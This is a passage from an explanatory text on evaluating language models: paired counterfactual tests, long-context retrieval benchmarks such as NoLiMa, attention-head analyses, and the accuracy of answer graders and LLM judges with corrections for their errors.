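
| How the model answers | Average over single versions | Both versions right |
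|---|---|---|
| Reads the passage | 100% | 100% |
| Picks at random each time | 25% | 6.25% |
| Always recalls 1869 | 50% | 0% |

If a question has four options and a model must answer both versions correctly to get credit, two independent random guesses succeed with probability ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. Repeating one remembered answer never succeeds, because the two versions have different correct answers.

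*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) applied the rule to whole novels in a benchmark called NoCha. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character. Most of the 67 books had come out in 2023 or 2024, so models were unlikely to know them from training. Each model received a full book and one claim at a time, and earned credit only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly. Flipping a coin for each claim gets half of the claims right but only ½ × ½ = 25% of the pairs. Always answering "true" also gets half of the claims right, but none of the pairs.

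GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, judged 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false claims correctly, but only 55.8% of the pairs. The first two figures don't determine the third. As *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, if the accuracies on the two halves are A₀ and A₁, the share of pairs with both right can be anything from

max(0, A₀ + A₁ − 1) to min(A₀, A₁)

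For GPT-4o the range is 53.4% to 75.9%, and its actual result is close to the bottom.

The underlying counts show why. Of 617 pairs, GPT-4o got both claims right in 344 and both wrong in only 15. In the other 258 it gave both claims the same label, true in 134 pairs and false in 124. If it had flipped a coin for each claim whenever it couldn't tell, we would expect about 129 pairs with both wrong, not 15. GPT-4o seems to have told the claims apart in a little over half the pairs and given both the same label in nearly all the rest. Single-claim scoring gives half credit for a same-label pair, and pair scoring gives none.

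The rule also penalizes a preference for one label. The small open model Gemma-10M, with a simple prompt, accepted 77.5% of the true claims but rejected only 18.7% of the false ones, and got 7.5% of the pairs right. A pair score below 25%, the score expected from random guessing, can therefore come from a habit of giving the same answer.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can pass a paired test and still reason badly. Three of the NoCha researchers checked five models' explanations for claims about books the researchers had read. Among the correctly judged claims, the share of explanations with errors ranged from 16.9% for Claude 3 Opus to 65.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude 3 Opus, for example, was right that one character admits to having had the same underwater dream as another, but it placed the scene after a rescue that happens much later in the book. These errors show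 that a correct pair isn't enough to establish sound reasoning, though they don't prove that the reasoning was unsound, since a written explanation may not match how a model reached its answer.

Even a crude rule can produce answers that depend perfectly on the evidence. A program could find the year in the canal passage, add the number of years mentioned after it, and decline to answer if there is no such number. It would respond correctly to all four edits in the table at the start of this section without checking that the second sentence is about the canal's opening.

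The program would fail if an edit changed the passage's scope. If the passage said that the first ships passed "through the northern half" ten years later, it would no longer establish when the canal opened, but the program would still answer 1869. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* reports that its agents' answers mostly followed the edited evidence, except when the edit changed the scope. A test of understanding therefore needs some edits that change the passage's meaning but keep its numbers and most of its words.

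## Finding evidence that shares no words with the question

A crude way to use evidence is to find the question's words in the passage and copy the word next to them. If a passage reads "The glorp was ziffled by Dana" and the question is "Who was the glorp ziffled by?", anyone can answer "Dana" without knowing what a glorp is.

Evaluators use the term literal overlap for words that a question shares with its evidence. In the canal item, this overlap leads to the wrong year, 1859, but in many benchmarks it leads to the right answer. To measure how much a model relies on it, evaluators write questions whose evidence uses different words. They have mostly done this with long texts, where the model has to find one relevant sentence among thousands.

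### Why repeated words make the search easy

The best-known test of such searching is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The evaluator hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack), asks about it, and varies the length of the text and the needle's position. Leading models soon got near-perfect scores, and many people concluded that they handled long texts reliably. Chroma, a company that works on search for AI applications, objects in its report *Context Rot* (2025) that the test mostly measures word matching. In one of Chroma's examples, the question is "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" Nine of its twelve words also appear in the needle, which says that the classmate's best tip was to write every week.

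Attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text, is well suited to matching words. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, for every earlier token. The better the match, the larger the share of attention the earlier token receives, and the more it influences what comes next. Units called attention heads make many such comparisons in parallel.

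*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) describes one common type, the induction head, as a copying device. When a token has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to write that token again. For example, if "ziffled by Dana" appeared earlier and the model has just written "The glorp was ziffled by", an induction head can make "Dana" more likely to come next.

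*HeadMem* (2026) found that the heads a Llama model uses to look things up in long texts missed evidence that shared no token with the question. When a question word had appeared earlier in the text, these heads put 9% of that word's attention on the tokens right after its earlier occurrences, compared with 0.4% for the model's other heads. Switching off 16 of the model's 1,024 heads lowered its score on a small long-text test from 82.5 to 54.4.

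*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that a token that followed a two-token match drew more than twice as much attention as one that followed a single-token match. But this kind of copying took up less than 2% of attention in ordinary prose, so models must have other ways of using earlier text.

A simplified calculation shows why a weak match suffers more in a long text. Suppose that every filler token gets the same matching score and the needle's score is higher by s. With N filler tokens, the needle's share of one head's attention is

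e^s / (e^s + N)

With a strong match (s = 10), the share falls from 96% among 1,000 filler tokens to 41% among 32,000. With a weaker match (s = 6), it falls from 29% to about 1%. Real models have many heads and process varied text, but the example shows how a model could easily make a connection within one page and miss it in a book.

### NoLiMa

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues built *NoLiMa* (2025) to remove the literal overlap from needle tests. In their main example, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden and inferring that someone who lives next to it has been to the city.

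This is a one-hop question, because one association connects it to the needle. A two-hop question requires two. For example, answering "Who has been to Saxony?" also requires knowing that Dresden is in that German state. Other needles rely on everyday knowledge, such as the fact that vegans don't eat fish.

To check that they had removed the overlap, the researchers measured ROUGE-1 precision, here the share of a question's words that also occur in the relevant text. It was 0.905 for the standard needle test and 0.069, or about one word in fourteen, for NoLiMa. In the Dresden example, the only shared word is "to".

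The haystacks came from books, which could contain misleading matches or a second correct answer. The researchers searched the text for words close in meaning to the questions' key terms and removed those that might mislead. They also had a language model flag passages that seemed to answer a question, and reviewed these by hand.

A model might also fail because it has never heard of the Semper Opera House. Each model therefore has a base score, which is its score on the same questions in short texts of 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens. The base score uses the best of the three results for each question, so it is slightly too high, and the drops measured on longer texts are slightly too large.

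GPT-4o, one of the best of 13 models tested in 2025, had a base score of 99.3% but scored only 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Eleven of the models fell below half their base scores at that length, although all 13 supposedly accepted at least 128,000 tokens. These models are now old, but the pattern is informative. GPT-4o's base score shows that it could recall nearly all of the necessary facts and make the inferences, so a lack of either ability can't explain its drop.

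The researchers then put literal matches back. When they asked directly who lived next to the Semper Opera House, accuracy stayed close to perfect even in long texts. Accuracy on the indirect question also improved when they listed several characters' names as options, which gave the model a name to match with the needle. Some of that improvement must come from lucky guesses, since the model could choose from a short list.

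Literal matches can also lower accuracy. In another run, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence that contained the question's keyword, such as one that mentioned Dresden without connecting it to any character. Accuracy then fell much faster with length than it had without the added sentence. The keyword seems to have distracted the models from the sentence with the relevant meaning.

### Wording, distractors and length

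Compared with the original, the direct question restores the shared words and also removes the need to know where the opera house is. Chroma points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question–needle pairs require outside knowledge, so the benchmark doesn't isolate matching by meaning.

Chroma therefore designed a test in which the needle states the answer and only its wording varies. Its researchers wrote eight needles for each of two questions. They used embedding models, which turn text into numbers that reflect its meaning, to measure how similar each needle was to its question. On short inputs, the better models among the 18 tested did well even with the least similar needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar ones. This supports the explanation that matching by meaning gets harder as the input grows, although the test used only two questions and the less similar needles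 were also more ambiguous.

Chroma also added distractors, which are sentences on the needle's topic that don't answer the question. For the question about the classmate's advice, one distractor gave a professor's best tip, another gave the classmate's worst advice, and a third gave the best advice from a classmate in high school. These share almost all of the question's important words, so rejecting them requires noticing differences such as "best" versus "worst" or "classmate" versus "professor". One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. When models failed with all four present, Claude models tended to respond that no answer could be found, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

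A needle can also be easy to find because it looks out of place. In a haystack of essays by the programmer Paul Graham, models did significantly better with needles about search technology than with needles about writing, a common topic in the essays. In a haystack of scientific papers, the choice of needle made little difference. NoLiMa could have a similar weakness, since a sentence about Yuki and an opera house may stand out in the middle of an unrelated novel. A model could then answer "Yuki" by picking out the odd sentence, without connecting the opera house to Dresden.

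Length itself also lowers accuracy. Du and colleagues, whose models could recite the evidence but still gave wrong answers, tried to rule out every other cause. They first replaced the irrelevant essays with blank space, then moved the evidence right next to the question, with the blank space in front of both. With 30,000 blank tokens, accuracy still fell by up to 17% for a small Mistral model and 20% for a small Llama model.

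Finally, they blocked attention to the filler. The models could then attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but the two still had position numbers that were far apart. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 41.7% on MMLU and from 97% to 47% at adding three numbers from a list. The filler could no longer distract the model, so its accuracy probably fell because its training rarely included such distances.

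Their remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant evidence, then answer from the copy alone. On school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. This method works only if the model can find the evidence, which NoLiMa makes difficult.

### Newer models

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) extended NoLiMa to newer models and much longer texts, of up to a million characters (roughly 200,000 to 250,000 tokens). The paper's needles are about two people's diets, for example that Stuart has been vegan for years. The one-hop question is who can't eat fish-based meals, and the two-hop question is who can't eat brandade, a dish made with salted cod.

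The table shows how many of 16 answers were right when the models gave only a name.

| Model | One-hop, 10,000 characters | One-hop, longest text | Two-hop, 10,000 characters | Two-hop, longest text | Longest text (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 1,000,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 1,000,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 9 | 14 | 8 | 700,000 |
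| GPT-4o | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 500,000 |

GPT-5 was almost perfect at every length, and stronger models have appeared since, but these questions seem to be easier than the original ones. GPT-4o got 14 of 16 two-hop questions right in a text of more than 100,000 tokens, whereas its score on the original benchmark had fallen to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Many more people write about vegans and fish than about the Semper Opera House, so the association between vegans and fish is probably stronger. GPT-5's result therefore doesn't show that it would do as well on all of NoLiMa. With 16 cases per cell, a difference of one or two answers means little.

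Banerjee and colleagues then required the models to cite the lines that supported their answers. Gemini 3 Flash's two-hop score rose at 13 of the 15 lengths and fell at none, while GPT-4o's fell at 8 of 10 and rose at none. The researchers suggest that citing helps some models organize their reasoning, but the prompts also differed in what they allowed. The original permitted "strong, logical inferences", while the citation prompt required models to use only the text and to answer "NA" if it wasn't sufficient. The text doesn't include the fact that brandade contains fish, so a model that followed this instruction strictly would answer "NA" and lose the point.

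Letting the models reason for up to three sentences before answering made a larger difference. With citations still required, it raised two-hop accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average and one-hop accuracy by only 2.2. Some two-hop failures therefore come from having to answer immediately.

To reduce reliance on outside knowledge, Banerjee and colleagues added a second sentence that states what the dish contains. They also made a version in which this sentence is false. For example, it says that falafel contains minced lamb, so according to the text a vegan can't eat it. On average, the models answered 76.2% of questions correctly when the second sentence was true and 69.2% when it was false. The share of answers that were both correct and backed by complete citations fell from 49.9% to 44.0%.

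The 69.2% may overstate how often the models accepted the false sentence. A question about who can't eat something already suggests a person with a restricted diet, so a model that finds the vegan can name that person without reading about falafel. The models cited the second sentence 4.6 points less often when it was false, which is when the answer depended on it. A missing citation doesn't prove that a model ignored the sentence, but a model that read carefully would be expected to cite it more often in that case.

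Frontier models still fail at other long-text tasks. In a needle test, a model can ignore the rest of the text once it has found the right sentence. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that require more checking. In one, the model searches a list of random letter strings, about 128,000 tokens long, for five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. The list also contains eight decoys, each in order except for one swapped pair. The best models did well on several of the basic tasks, but accuracy generally fell sharply as the researchers added decoys and other difficulties.

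Questions about a whole collection of documents are harder for a different reason. In *CorpusQA* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2% with 128,000 tokens of documents and 50.7% with a million, and the scores of the other models tested at both sizes also dropped substantially. Besides being longer, a larger collection contains more facts to find and combine.

### Failed search or failed comprehension

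NoLiMa's questions are hard to answer by guessing. The names in the needles are random, so a model can't have learned in training that Yuki has been to Dresden, and a book contains too many other names for a random pick to succeed often. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the model found the needle. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have missed the needle, lacked a necessary fact, or failed to draw the conclusion.

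The base score largely rules out missing facts for a model like GPT-4o. Work on the inside of models also suggests that finding evidence and recalling facts are separate abilities. Gema and colleagues looked for the heads that retrieve by meaning. Earlier methods had looked for heads that attend to the very word the model goes on to write, which can't work if the answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower is "Yuki". Gema and colleagues instead calculated how much each head raises the score of the correct answer:

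contribution = attention to a position × how strongly the information passed on from there favours the answer

They then subtracted the average contribution from the rest of the text. In their illustration, the head that matters gives the needle only 8% of its attention but contributes a lot towards "Yuki", while another head gives it 30% but passes on nothing that favours "Yuki".

Disabling the 50 heads that ranked highest by this measure reduced Qwen3-8B's score on one-hop NoLiMa questions from 0.401 to zero. Disabling 50 random heads had little effect, and disabling the 50 best copying heads lowered the score to 0.292. Without the top 50 heads, the model could still say which country Paris is in and add two numbers, so a model can fail NoLiMa completely while keeping its stored knowledge and simple arithmetic.

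Another way to test for failed search is to do part of the searching for the model. In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) split NoLiMa texts into short passages, ranked them using a model's internal representations, and gave that model only the top passages. The small open model Nemotron-3-Nano scored 1.0% with the full 128,000-token text and 24.8% with the selected passages, so much of its failure on the full text did not come from misunderstanding the needle. But selecting passages also shortens the input, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that this helps by itself. An evaluator could separate the two effects by keeping the whole text and repeating the needle just before the question, where a recovery in accuracy would mean that search had been the problem.

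Search and comprehension are hard to separate when the question and the evidence share no words. Banerjee and colleagues also tried an ordinary search program that ranks lines by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. In texts of a million characters, it had to return 96 of about 5,730 lines to be sure of including the evidence for one-hop questions, and 890 for two-hop questions. A sentence about lactose intolerance doesn't look relevant to a question about cappuccino until the reader thinks of milk. The model has to make part of the inference before it can recognize the evidence, so a failed search may be a failure to understand what the question requires.

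## Grading answers by meaning instead of exact wording

Many of the scores in the earlier sections depend on a grader deciding whether a free response agrees with the reference answer. A correct response can be worded in many ways, and a wrong one can share most of its words with the reference answer. If the reference answer to the canal question is "1869", then "ten years after work began" is correct even though it shares no words with it, and "1896" is wrong even though it has the same four digits.

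The grader's mistakes can also favour one kind of model over another. A strict grader may fail a model that read the passage and put the answer in its own words, while a lenient one may pass a vague guess.

### Counting shared words

The simplest rule is exact match. A program converts the response and the answer key to lowercase, removes punctuation and articles, and passes the response only if the two are then identical. This rule almost never passes a wrong answer, but it rejects many right ones. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "NE Patriots" when the key is "New England Patriots".

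One remedy is to add more accepted answers to the answer key. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) took alternative names from databases and added them to the answer keys of three benchmarks. Exact-match scores rose on all three. But a list of names won't include answers phrased as descriptions, such as "ten years after work began".

Another remedy is to give partial credit for shared words. Token F1 combines precision (P), the share of the response's words that are in the key, with recall (R), the share of the key's words that are in the response:

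F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose that the key is "The canal opened in November 1869", which has five words once the program removes "the".

| Response | Correct | P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The canal opened in November 1896 | no | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 1869 | yes | 1 | 1/5 | 0.33 |
| Ten years after work began | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong year gets the highest score because every word counts equally, including the only one that matters.

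Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, identified two faults in F1 that this example shows. F1 falsely implies degrees of correctness, since an answer with the wrong year isn't 80% right. It is also computed without the question. The response "1869" gets the same F1 against the key "November 1869" whether the question asks for the year or the month, though it answers only the question about the year.

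Bulian and colleagues proposed a different standard, answer equivalence, under which a response passes if it is equivalent to the key or improves on it. The standard is asymmetric, so "17 November 1869" passes when the key is "1869", but "1869" may fail when the key is "17 November 1869". They published more than 23,000 human judgments of answers to SQuAD questions and trained a small language model, BEM, to imitate such judgments. They found that BEM came much closer to the human judgments than F1 did.

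These measures came out just before chatbots made answers longer. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) found that word matching fails completely when a plausible answer is missing from the answer key, and that the longer answers from language models made this problem worse. Automated graders also had trouble spotting claims that the models had made up. Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that there seemed to be no substitute for human evaluation at that time.

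*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows how each kind of grader goes wrong on answers that five older systems, including ChatGPT, gave to short factual questions. Human annotators looked up the facts for 400 of them. In the table, the lenient error is the average score that wrong answers received, and the strict error is the average amount by which right answers fell short of full marks. A perfect grader would have 0 for both.

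| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 |
| Key appears anywhere in the response | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| LLM judge with the key | 0.027 | 0.198 |

Exact match rejected 82% of the right answers. In a separate pilot by Feng and colleagues, where the models were told to answer concisely, it rejected only 42%, so long answers are probably a large part of the problem. BEM is too lenient. It was trained on short SQuAD answers, which may be why it gave wrong answers in this collection almost 0.4 points on average.

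### Answer matching

By 2025, language models had become much better graders. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that evaluators should therefore stop showing models multiple-choice options. A model should answer freely, and a second model should compare its response with the answer key.

They argue in part that the answer options reveal too much, as earlier options-only tests also showed. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the right option without seeing the question, using one part of each benchmark for training and another for testing. The last column of the table corrects for lucky guesses the same way as the earlier table of scores without images.

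| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

The trained model scored even higher on GoldenSwag than on the original HellaSwag, so the filtering by Chizhov and colleagues left many clues in place. MMLU-Pro and MMLU look similar before the correction, but after it, the options reveal nearly twice as much about the answer in MMLU-Pro as in MMLU. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the extra options, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote. In one chemistry question, nine of the ten options end in "J/K" and the right answer is just "0".

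As with the model trained on chest X-ray questions, ordinary models may not detect such clues. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored just 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the answer options.

In answer matching, the second model, called the matcher, sees the question, the key and the response. Its instructions are to judge only whether the response matches the key, not whether it is correct. To match, the response must contain at least as much information as the key, in any wording. It may be more specific, so "Labrador" matches the key "dog", and it may include other possible answers. Numbers must be within 1% of the key.

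That last rule suits calculations but not dates. 1859 and 1869 differ by about 0.5%, so a matcher that followed the instructions literally would accept 1859, which is what a model would answer if it copied the only year in the canal passage. The matcher would accept any year from 1851 to 1887. A sensible matcher would probably make an exception for dates, but evaluators who reuse the prompt should add one to it.

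#### Agreement with human graders

Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's π, because plain agreement can be high for a useless grader. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a grader that passes everything agrees with a perfect one 70% of the time. Scott's π subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected from how often the two graders pass answers. A perfect grader scores 1, and the grader that passes everything scores slightly below 0.

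The first comparison used MATH, a set of competition math problems for which a program can reliably check free-form answers. The table shows how closely other methods matched that program's results on which problems a small Qwen model had solved.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 compares the response with the key | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters compares the response with the key | 0.97 |
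| DeepSeek V3 judges the response without the key | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| The tested model picks from the options | 0.26 |

A tiny model with the answer key graded better than a model about 400 times its size without it. The model with the key only has to recognize whether two expressions mean the same thing, while the one without it has to work out whether the answer is right, which can be almost as hard as solving the problem.

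The low figure for multiple choice arose mostly because the model picked the right option for problems that it couldn't solve without seeing the options. Such cases made up 85% of the disagreements. Judging each option separately gave almost the same overall accuracy as answer matching (about 50% and 52%), but often on different problems, so similar scores don't mean that two methods agree about what a model can do.

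For questions answered in words, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses each to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. They kept only the questions that made sense without options and had a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. The best matchers agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the answer key did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

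#### Changes in rankings

Chandak and colleagues checked whether multiple-choice tests, despite their flaws, still rank models correctly. They found that the order of 17 models changed when the models had to answer freely. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. The researchers suggest that companies had tuned these three for conversation, where nobody supplies options. Using a different matcher did not significantly change the order.

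Scores also fell by more than 20% on GPQA Diamond, and the best model got about 60%. These models are all old now, but a benchmark that looks too easy as a multiple-choice test may still be useful when the choices are removed.

Answer matching doesn't suit every question. Removing the unsuitable ones cut the datasets by more than half and left fewer questions on law, history and psychology. Answer matching also fails when several different answers are right and the answer key lists only one. It removes the clues in the options, but a model can still recall the answer instead of reading it.

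### How far wording alone can move a score

*NS-ST-GraphRAG* (Lin, 2026) graded the same answers by wording and by meaning. DeepSeek-V3.2 was given the relevant chapters of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel, and answered 104 questions about it. Each answer key had two parts. Under the strict rule, each part of the model's answer had to reproduce the key or the supporting passage, or share at least eight consecutive characters with one of them. Under the other rule, a second model, which also had the chapters, judged each part by its meaning.

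The model scored 0.231 when graded by the strict rule and 0.915 when graded by meaning. Experts had paraphrased the novel when they wrote the answer keys, and only 10 of the 104 keys can be put together from the novel's exact words. A model that quoted the novel accurately would therefore have failed almost every question if Lin had not also accepted the supporting passages.

The gap is somewhat smaller than it appears because the two scores cover different sets of questions. The judge returned a verdict on only 71 of the 104 answers. It failed to return the other 33, often because it spent its whole output allowance on reasoning. If those 33 count as wrong, the score by meaning falls to 0.625, still almost three times the strict score.

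The choice of rule also changes how much the model seems to gain from reading. Under the strict rule, it scored 0.125 without the chapters, and the context gain was 0.106. When answers were graded by meaning, with missing verdicts counted as wrong in both conditions, it scored 0.250 without the chapters and 0.625 with them, a gain of 0.375. An evaluator using only the strict rule would have concluded that the chapters helped only a little.

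### Correct answers that the key leaves out

An LLM judge that relies on the answer key can mark down correct answers that the key leaves out. Of the answers that the collection's own labels rejected in their main test, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% were factually correct. Some keys were out of date and others were incomplete. In their earlier development work, judges with only the key gave 26 such answers about 0.3 points on average, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

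FactForm, their own grader, therefore uses the key first and outside facts second. A language model searches Wikipedia using the question alone and writes a short note of the facts, so the answer can't influence what it finds. A judge then fills in a form, and a program turns the form into a score:

- An answer that matches the key, or is more specific and consistent with it, gets 1.
- If the answer doesn't match, the note decides. Support gives 1 and contradiction gives 0.
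- If the note doesn't settle the matter, an answer that is less precise than the key gets 0.85, and one that covers only part of what was asked gets 0.6.
- A completely different answer then gets 0.75, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the judge thinks it correct, is unsure or thinks it wrong.
- A false statement about the very thing asked cuts the score to a quarter.

The final score gives 90% of the weight to this number and 10% to the judge's overall estimate that the answer is right. FactForm's strict error was 0.082, less than half that of the LLM judge in the table above, but its lenient error was higher (0.073 against 0.027) and it cost about four times as much. The LLM judge was more accurate on answers that the collection's labels accepted, so the extra search is worthwhile mainly when the key is incomplete.

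FactForm would be a poor choice for tests that alter the evidence, which need a grader that judges answers by the key alone. If the canal passage is changed to read "thirty-seven years later", the key becomes 1896. A model that ignores the passage and recalls 1869 would be wrong by this key, but FactForm would give it close to full marks because a Wikipedia note would support its answer.

#### Choosing a confidence measure

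Grading errors can also spoil decisions based on the grades. Feng and colleagues studied how a developer decides when a model should abstain. A model can output the probability that its answer is right, and the developer can use that probability directly or adjust it with a formula fitted to past results. Developers often compare these options by the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability used and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

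In one of their examples, the model is right and states a confidence of 1.00, which the formula lowers to 0.72. With the correct label, the stated confidence is better, at 0 against 0.078. But exact match marks the answer wrong because its wording isn't in the key. The stated confidence now gets 1 and the adjusted one 0.518, so the adjusted one looks better. In general, a grading error moves the comparison between rules a and b by

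−2 (p_a − p_b)(s − y)

where s is the score the grader gave and y the score it should have given. Here that is −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56, the whole difference between the two comparisons. If both rules give the same confidence, the error does no harm. When a grader only ever errs by rejecting right answers, as exact match did in the pilot, every error favours the less confident rule.

In the pilot, which had 141 answers, the rules chosen with exact-match grades looked 0.239 better than the stated confidence but were 0.103 worse by human grades. If the model had answered only when its confidence was at least 0.8, these rules would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. On a new set of questions, the loss was 0.017 and could have been due to chance, so the usual size of the effect is uncertain, although the mechanism is certain.

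### Correcting for a judge's errors

If people have graded some of the same answers as an LLM judge, an evaluator can estimate how often the judge errs and adjust its scores. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) provide the necessary numbers in *Beyond Case Law*. They asked models real questions about South Korean fire-safety law, and GPT-4o judged the responses against the fire agency's official replies. Two of the researchers also graded GPT-4o's own responses.

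| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the judge passed 62.1% and the humans passed 72.0%. In nearly all its errors, the judge failed an answer that the humans had passed, so the errors didn't cancel out.

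Two rates describe the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, 61.2/72.0 = 0.85. Its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, 27.1/28.0 = 0.97. If the true share of correct answers is p, the judge passes a share

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

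For these answers, p = (0.621 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.591 / 0.82 = 0.72. This must match the human figure because the two rates come from the same answers. The formula is useful for answers that no person has graded.

For example, the judge passed 24.5% of GPT-4o's answers when it had no legal texts and 59.0% when it had the right ones. If the judge's error rates hold in both conditions, the corrected figures are 26% and 68%, so the texts improved the score by 42 points rather than 34.5. Whenever a judge has the same error rates in two conditions, it shrinks the difference between their scores, here to 82% of its true size.

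#### When the correction transfers

The correction works for another model if the judge would reject the same share of that model's correct answers and pass the same share of its wrong ones. The two models can differ in accuracy, but they need to make similar kinds of mistakes and phrase their correct answers in ways that are equally easy for the judge to recognize.

When given the right legal texts, Exaone 3.5 7.8B passed 47.3% of the time. Correcting this figure with GPT-4o's rates gives 54%. But if the judge recognized only 70% of Exaone's correct answers, the true figure would be 66%. Someone would have to grade some of Exaone's answers by hand to know which correction is right.

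Using rates from a different judge and benchmark is even less safe. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents, people checked a Qwen judge on 300 of GPT-5.2's answers. The judge agreed with them on 92.67% and wrongly rejected 15 correct answers. This implies that it accepted 7 wrong ones, so its sensitivity and specificity were both about 0.93. Applying these rates to the fire-safety answers would give a corrected score of 64% instead of 72%.

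A judge's reliability may also depend on who wrote the answer. *BenGER* (2026) had people and a GPT-5.4 mini judge grade solutions to German legal problems. The judge agreed with the people about whether a solution should pass more closely for 30 human-written solutions (Cohen's κ, a measure similar to Scott's π, was 0.60) than for 15 written by language models (0.40). With so few solutions, the difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to validate a judge on human answers and then use it to grade models' answers.

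Changing the judge affects scores more than rankings. In *BenGER*, a more lenient judge passed 88% of the solutions, or 58% after correcting for how much higher its grades were than human grades. But it ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order as the first judge, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The formula predicts this if a judge is about equally strict with every system.

The correction adjusts totals but doesn't identify which answers the judge got wrong. This limits its use in the paired tests described in the section on changed evidence, where a model must answer both versions of an item correctly. If the judge passes each correct answer with probability 0.85, independently of the other, a model that gets every pair right will receive credit for only about 72% of them (0.85 × 0.85).

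### How leniency rewards guessing

Suppose a model has learned that the canal opened in the 1860s, but not in which year. If it picks a year from that decade at random, it will be right one time in ten. Under a lenient grader, it can use the decade in other ways that are more likely to be marked correct.

A model can give a broad answer, such as "in the 1860s". A grader that requires at least as much information as the key will reject this answer. FactForm would give it 0.85 before the final adjustment if the Wikipedia note didn't settle the question. That score is generous when the question asks for the year, but reasonable when the key is more precise than the question requires.

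The model can also list several years. If a rule accepts any response containing the key, listing all ten years of the decade always succeeds. The same rule accepts "The canal did not open in 1869". *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a measure of this kind, which gives full credit if the correct answer appears anywhere in a list. If a model can't choose between four equally likely diagnoses, naming two instead of one doubles its expected score. The paper also reports a second measure that takes the correct answer's position into account.

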